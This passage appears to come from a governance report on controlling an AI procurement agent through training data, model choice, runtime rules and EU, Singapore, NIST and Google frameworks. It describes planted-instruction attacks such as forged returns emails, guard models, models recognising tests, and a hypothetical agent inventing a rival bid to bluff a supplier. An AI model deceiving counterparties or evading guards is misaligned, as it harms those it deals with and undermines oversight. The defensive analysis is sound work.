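The approval limit does well on all of these. The purchasing database holds the price before the order goes out, comparing a total with 5,000 takes no judgement, and a supplier may refuse to take back shipped goods. Koch rates the requirement as highly suitable for runtime enforcement. The mistaken bearings order, at $12,000, would exceed the limit in either currency.

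Koch rates fair ranking as poorly suited. Evidence of unfairness may appear only after months, when someone notices that small suppliers never win an order. The firm's staff may also disagree about whether fairness means that the lowest price wins or that new suppliers get a chance. The fourth step assigns each requirement to one or more layers of control, and Koch assigns this one to the design of the ranking method, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. The fifth step is to name the evidence and the owner, because nobody can audit the control without them.

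Koch warns against narrowing a broad requirement into a misleading rule, and he counts a badly placed runtime rule as a design failure even if it runs correctly. If the firm replaced a vague requirement with one that software can count, such as capping each supplier at 40% of the firm's orders, a policy engine would enforce the cap perfectly, but the ranking might still favour suppliers who write fluent English. A more modest rule would hold back any ranking that lacks a stated reason for each rejected supplier. This wouldn't make the ranking fair, but it would let the auditors check the reasons.

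Koch acknowledges that nobody has tested the method empirically. His criteria have no weights, so two reviewers could disagree about a requirement that is easy to observe but takes judgement, such as questioning a supplier's odd excuse for a delay. The method is most useful as a checklist for a design meeting, because it makes participants state what information the software would need and when.

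### Adding training data and model choice

Koch mentions datasets and model choice, but his method puts everything decided at design time in a single layer, including tool permissions and sandboxes. The procurement firm needs a finer division because it can remove one of the agent's tools the same day but can't change the data the model was pretrained on.

A requirement suits training data when it is the same for every customer and doesn't depend on the facts of a particular task. Withholding knowledge of how to enhance a virus meets both conditions, but the €5,000 limit meets neither, because other firms have other limits and this one may change next quarter. Training only makes bad conduct rarer, so a requirement that allows no exceptions also needs a control at runtime.

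Model choice suits requirements that a firm can measure before deployment and on which models differ noticeably. Resistance to planted instructions is the clearest example. Part of the fairness requirement also qualifies, because the firm could give each candidate model last year's quotes twice, with the suppliers' names swapped the second time, and see whether the ranking depends on the names or the offers.

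The next table applies this to the four hazards. Each cell lists a control, the kind of evidence behind it and the main gap, in that order.

| Hazard | Training data | Model choice | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the agent's user | Filtering out rare dangerous knowledge. Experiments on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The agent may look the knowledge up. | Long tests with a simulated malicious user. One developer's comparison of open-weight models. The test left out weapons and hacking. | Permissions, spending limits and classifiers. Benchmarks and attacks by hired testers. A dishonest order can obey every rule. |
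| Planted instructions | Training on strong attacks. Experiments that include adaptive attacks. Some attacks pass as a necessary step in the user's task. | Comparing attack success rates. Saved attacks and live competitions. An average rate may not fit the firm's own agent. | Rules on arguments and on where data came from. Benchmarks, mostly with fixed attacks. False information may contain no instruction. |
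| Misconduct by the model itself | Repairing scoring loopholes and adding examples of good conduct. Experiments, few of them on agents. A little later training can undo the effect. | Tasks the agent can't finish honestly. A handful of runs. The model may recognise the test. | A guard model that reviews tool calls. Company tests with few real cases. The guard may share the agent's blind spots. |
| Simple error | Demonstrations of correct tool use. Fine-tuning experiments. The same training made models complete more harmful tasks. | Replaying past orders. The firm's own tests. Rare mistakes take many trials to appear. | Checking amounts against the firm's records. Repeated runs in simulated customer service. The check covers only mistakes that someone foresaw. |

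At all three stages, the evidence that controls work is weakest for misconduct by the model itself, so that is where the firm has the most reason to limit what the agent can do at all. For simple errors, a runtime check takes little effort and doesn't need the developer's cooperation. For dangerous knowledge, by contrast, the developer has to act first.

How many of the cells are worth funding depends on what the agent does. Syed and colleagues sort agents into four tiers by the consequences of failure. Drafting text that a person reviews is in the lowest tier, scheduling and research are in the second, and managing financial accounts is in the third, where harm is significant but recoverable. A single procurement agent can do all of these, so the firm should assign a tier to each action instead of to the agent. Otherwise, it may protect payments with safeguards it chose for drafting emails.

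### How quickly each stage can change

Suppose the firm discovers a new scam on a Friday, in which forged emails ask the agent to send faulty bearings to a false returns address. A programmer can write a rule that afternoon to block any returns address missing from the firm's records. Testing the rule on old orders, to see which legitimate ones it would have blocked, might take until Monday.

Changing the model takes longer because the firm first has to run hundreds of test attacks on the new one, even though the switch may be a single line in a configuration file.

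Changes to training data take the longest, and only the developer can make most of them. Pretraining takes weeks or months. Chen and colleagues' later training against planted instructions took only hours, but the procurement firm would still have to report the trick, persuade the developer that it matters and wait for a release.

A control that is quick to add is also quick to remove. A manager in a hurry can delete the rule on returns addresses, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. But mistakes made in training are slow to fix, especially in an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. For an urgent problem, the firm should start with a runtime rule, then use slower changes to reduce its reliance on that rule.

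#### What a new model does to old rules

Rules that refer only to facts outside the model keep their meaning after an update. For example, an order above €5,000 needs a manager's approval whichever model proposes it. But an update can greatly change how many orders need approval, and the manager reviews them less carefully as requests accumulate.

Other rules depend on the old model's habits. Suppose the firm holds any order whose quantity differs from the number in the manager's request. The old model always ordered "400 pieces", so the rule rarely held a good order. The new model correctly orders "40 packs", and the rule holds every order of bearings. Worse, a rule that looks for risky actions in one tool would miss them if the new model prefers to take them with another.

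Two kinds of control need more than a review when the model is replaced. Where the model writes the policy, as with Progent, a new model may write a looser one. A linear probe is fitted to one model's activations, so its owner has to refit it for the new model.

Little direct evidence exists on how well a set of rules keeps working after a model update. Reddy and colleagues advised auditing gates separately for each model. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, Progent helped one model much more than another, but the two were unrelated models rather than successive versions of the same one.

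Retests after any update should therefore cover the rules as well as the model. The firm can run the same saved tasks through the old and new versions and count how often each rule applies. If a rule that stopped 30 calls now stops 300, or none, someone should find out why before the new version goes live.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the most detailed law on which party has which duties. Under the Act, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, and a deployer is one that uses a system in its work. A firm that builds an agent on someone else's model for its own use can be both the provider and the deployer of that agent, while the model has a different provider.

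The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a listed use, in areas such as employment, and others because they are safety components of regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed these duties. They now apply to systems with listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to those in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Papers written before the change may give the old dates, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

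| Duty | Who carries it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the content used in training | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Document the model's capabilities and limits for those who build on it | Providers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for many open-source ones | 2 August 2025 |
| Meet quality criteria for training, validation and test data | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
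| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Follow the instructions, assign overseers, monitor the system and keep logs | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The start date for the duties on general-purpose models, a category that includes most backbone models, did not change. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the date as August 2025 and notes special rules for models already on the market by then. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, therefore calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary.

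Buying bearings isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so most of the duties in the table wouldn't apply to the procurement firm. If the firm used the same agent to screen applicants for warehouse jobs, it would have to meet the duties in the last row, even if the software barely changed. If it had also built the agent itself, it would have to meet the duties in the two rows above as well.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the deployers' duties, the firm would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It would have to monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it had reason to think that even proper use could present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It would also have to tell the affected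 workers and their representatives before it started using the system.

These duties rely on a competent person with authority to notice a bad decision. The experiments on approval fatigue suggest that whether the person notices depends heavily on the number and wording of the requests they see, so a firm could appoint a well-trained overseer and still get little protection. The duty to keep logs is simpler, but it covers only logs under the deployer's control. If a platform holds the record of the agent's tool calls, the firm should make sure it can access that record.

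The amended law could also discourage updates. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The regulation's explanation of this rule leaves unclear whether replacing the backbone model counts as a significant change. A cautious firm might therefore keep an older, more vulnerable model rather than risk bringing its system under the rules.

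European Union law leaves the choice of stage to the provider in one area. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including systems that foreseeably can do so and lack adequate safeguards. The European Union lists possible safeguards at every stage of a system's life, such as data cleaning, refusal training, runtime guardrails and usage restrictions. A provider may choose any combination that demonstrably prevents such images or sufficiently reduces their likelihood. This approach is sensible for agents too, because the best stage for a control changes as the technology does. But it requires a reliable way to measure the result, which is easier for images than for a long series of tool calls.

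### Singapore, NIST and Google

Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance written specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority released the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, an organisation should limit an agent's tools and autonomy before deploying it, make particular people accountable at set checkpoints, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users enough information to use it responsibly. Most of this falls to the deployer and concerns permissions, approval and testing, so it fits the procurement firm much better than the EU's rules for high-risk systems do. But a supplier harmed by the agent couldn't claim that a breach of the framework was itself a breach of law.

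In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on technical standards. Koch cites its AI Agent Standards Initiative and a draft on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, both from February 2026. Several other controls depend on identity. If the procurement agent logs in as the purchasing director, the order system can't distinguish the agent's orders from the director's, and nobody can fill in the first part of Koch's tuple. If the agent has its own identity, the log can record that it placed the order and on whose behalf.

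None of these instruments contains a rule that a policy engine could run. Koch argues that an organisation can satisfy the general AI management standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization while its agent still lacks meaningful runtime controls. Someone at the firm has to translate such documents into runnable rules, as in his example.

Google's *Controls*, part of the company's security guidance, sorts controls by who can implement them. "Model creators" develop the models, and "model consumers" are the organisations that build on them.

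| Party | Controls |
|---|---|
| Model creators only | Managing training data, removing poisoned or sensitive data |
| Model consumers only | Agent permissions, user approval of actions, logging of agent activity |
| Both | Checking inputs and outputs, adversarial training and testing, red teaming, incident response |

The division is realistic, because a developer doesn't know that the maintenance manager's budget is smaller than the director's, and the firm can't clean a training set it has never seen. But Google sells models, and in its map it assigns every agent-specific control to the customer. A developer could take on some of that work, for example by shipping its agent software with a policy engine that blocks any call without a matching rule.

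The map also has no entry for choosing a model, although published tests show large differences in security between models. Its "model consumers" category covers both the platform that builds an agent and the business that uses it. On HubSpot's builder, which selects the model automatically, the business can't perform some of the tasks assigned to consumers. A third column for the platform would show the business what it has to ask the platform for.

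### Answering for a model that the deployer can't inspect

Suppose the agent tells Brandt about a rival bid that doesn't exist, and Brandt finds out. Brandt will complain to the firm, whose name was on the email. The cause might be a few hundred negotiation transcripts in the model's post-training data, in which bluffing earned a good price. The firm can apologise, add a guard or change models, but it can't find or remove the transcripts. Syed and colleagues call one version of this problem an accountability gap, where nobody can identify a liable party after an agent causes harm.

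The EU splits supervision in a similar way. The European Commission's AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models and over most agents that providers build on their own models. Other deployers answer to national authorities. A national authority investigating the firm would therefore see the email and the firm's logs, but a different body would supervise the model that wrote the email.

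#### Publishing what went into the model

One remedy is to make developers describe their training data publicly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the template for the required summary is meant to increase transparency and help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. Developers who release their models as open source are not exempt, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*.

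A summary of this kind can help a newspaper find out whether a developer used its articles. It is much less useful to a firm that wants to know whether a model has learned to bluff, because such behavior may depend on a small set of examples and on how the developer rewarded them. Developers' disclosures about their safety filters are similarly general.

One objection to fuller access is that developers treat the composition of their data as a trade secret. Another is that a list of what a filter removed could guide someone collecting dangerous material. A technical objection seems stronger. The experiments on subliminal learning and data poisoning show that even a person who reads the data may not be able to predict what a model will learn from it.

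#### Passing information down the supply chain

A second approach is for developers to give information privately to the firms that build on their models. *Article 53 obligations for providers of general purpose AI models* reprints the Act's text, which requires documentation that gives those firms a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations. Because of the exemption for open-source models, a firm that downloads one may have no right to this documentation, even though it can examine every parameter.

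The July amendments go further for high-risk systems. When a firm turns someone else's system into a high-risk one and becomes its new provider, the original provider must share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. Companies that supply a model or tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and technical access they will provide. Member states can fine those that don't.

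A deployer would probably benefit more from a list of known failure modes and access for testing than from any description of the training data. If a developer's tests had shown that its model sometimes invents rival bids, the developer could have told the procurement firm in one sentence, and the firm could have put a person in charge of negotiations. Attackers might use the same list, and although a confidentiality agreement reduces that risk, it protects less as more customers receive the list.

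The new duties have other weaknesses. The original provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious provider might include that ban in every contract. The duty to agree terms in writing covers open-weight general-purpose models, but a developer probably could not negotiate with everyone who downloads its files. And since neither duty applies outside high-risk uses, the procurement firm would still have only the general documentation when faced with Brandt's complaint.

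#### Recording the path from data to action

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes an auditable chain from source data through retrieval, inference and decision to the action and its effects. The chain would record a minimum set of fields at each stage and add an entry whenever one agent hands work to another.

For the procurement firm, such a chain could show which quotes the agent had read before it wrote to Brandt, and that no rival bid was among them. That would establish that the model made the bid up rather than misreading a document. The firm couldn't trace the invention to a training example, because it has no record of what happened before the model's release, but it could give the developer a better-documented case to investigate than a customer's complaint usually provides.

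The firm also has to give information to the developer or regulator, who can't see how it runs its agent. The firm could offer technical proof that a particular guardrail ran on every call. Koch cites research on such proofs and concludes from it that showing a guardrail ran doesn't show that the agent was safe. For example, the agent could still invent a bid if the guardrail has no rule against invented bids.

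Until the law covers ordinary agents, the firm's best tool is its contract. The firm can ask the platform or developer for notice before a model changes, a list of known failure modes, access to complete logs and a person to contact after an incident. In return, it can offer to report the failures it finds. Developers need these reports because they can't anticipate every job their models will do. A manufacturer that buys bearings has little bargaining power over a frontier AI company, so it may get such terms only if its platform negotiates them for all its customers.
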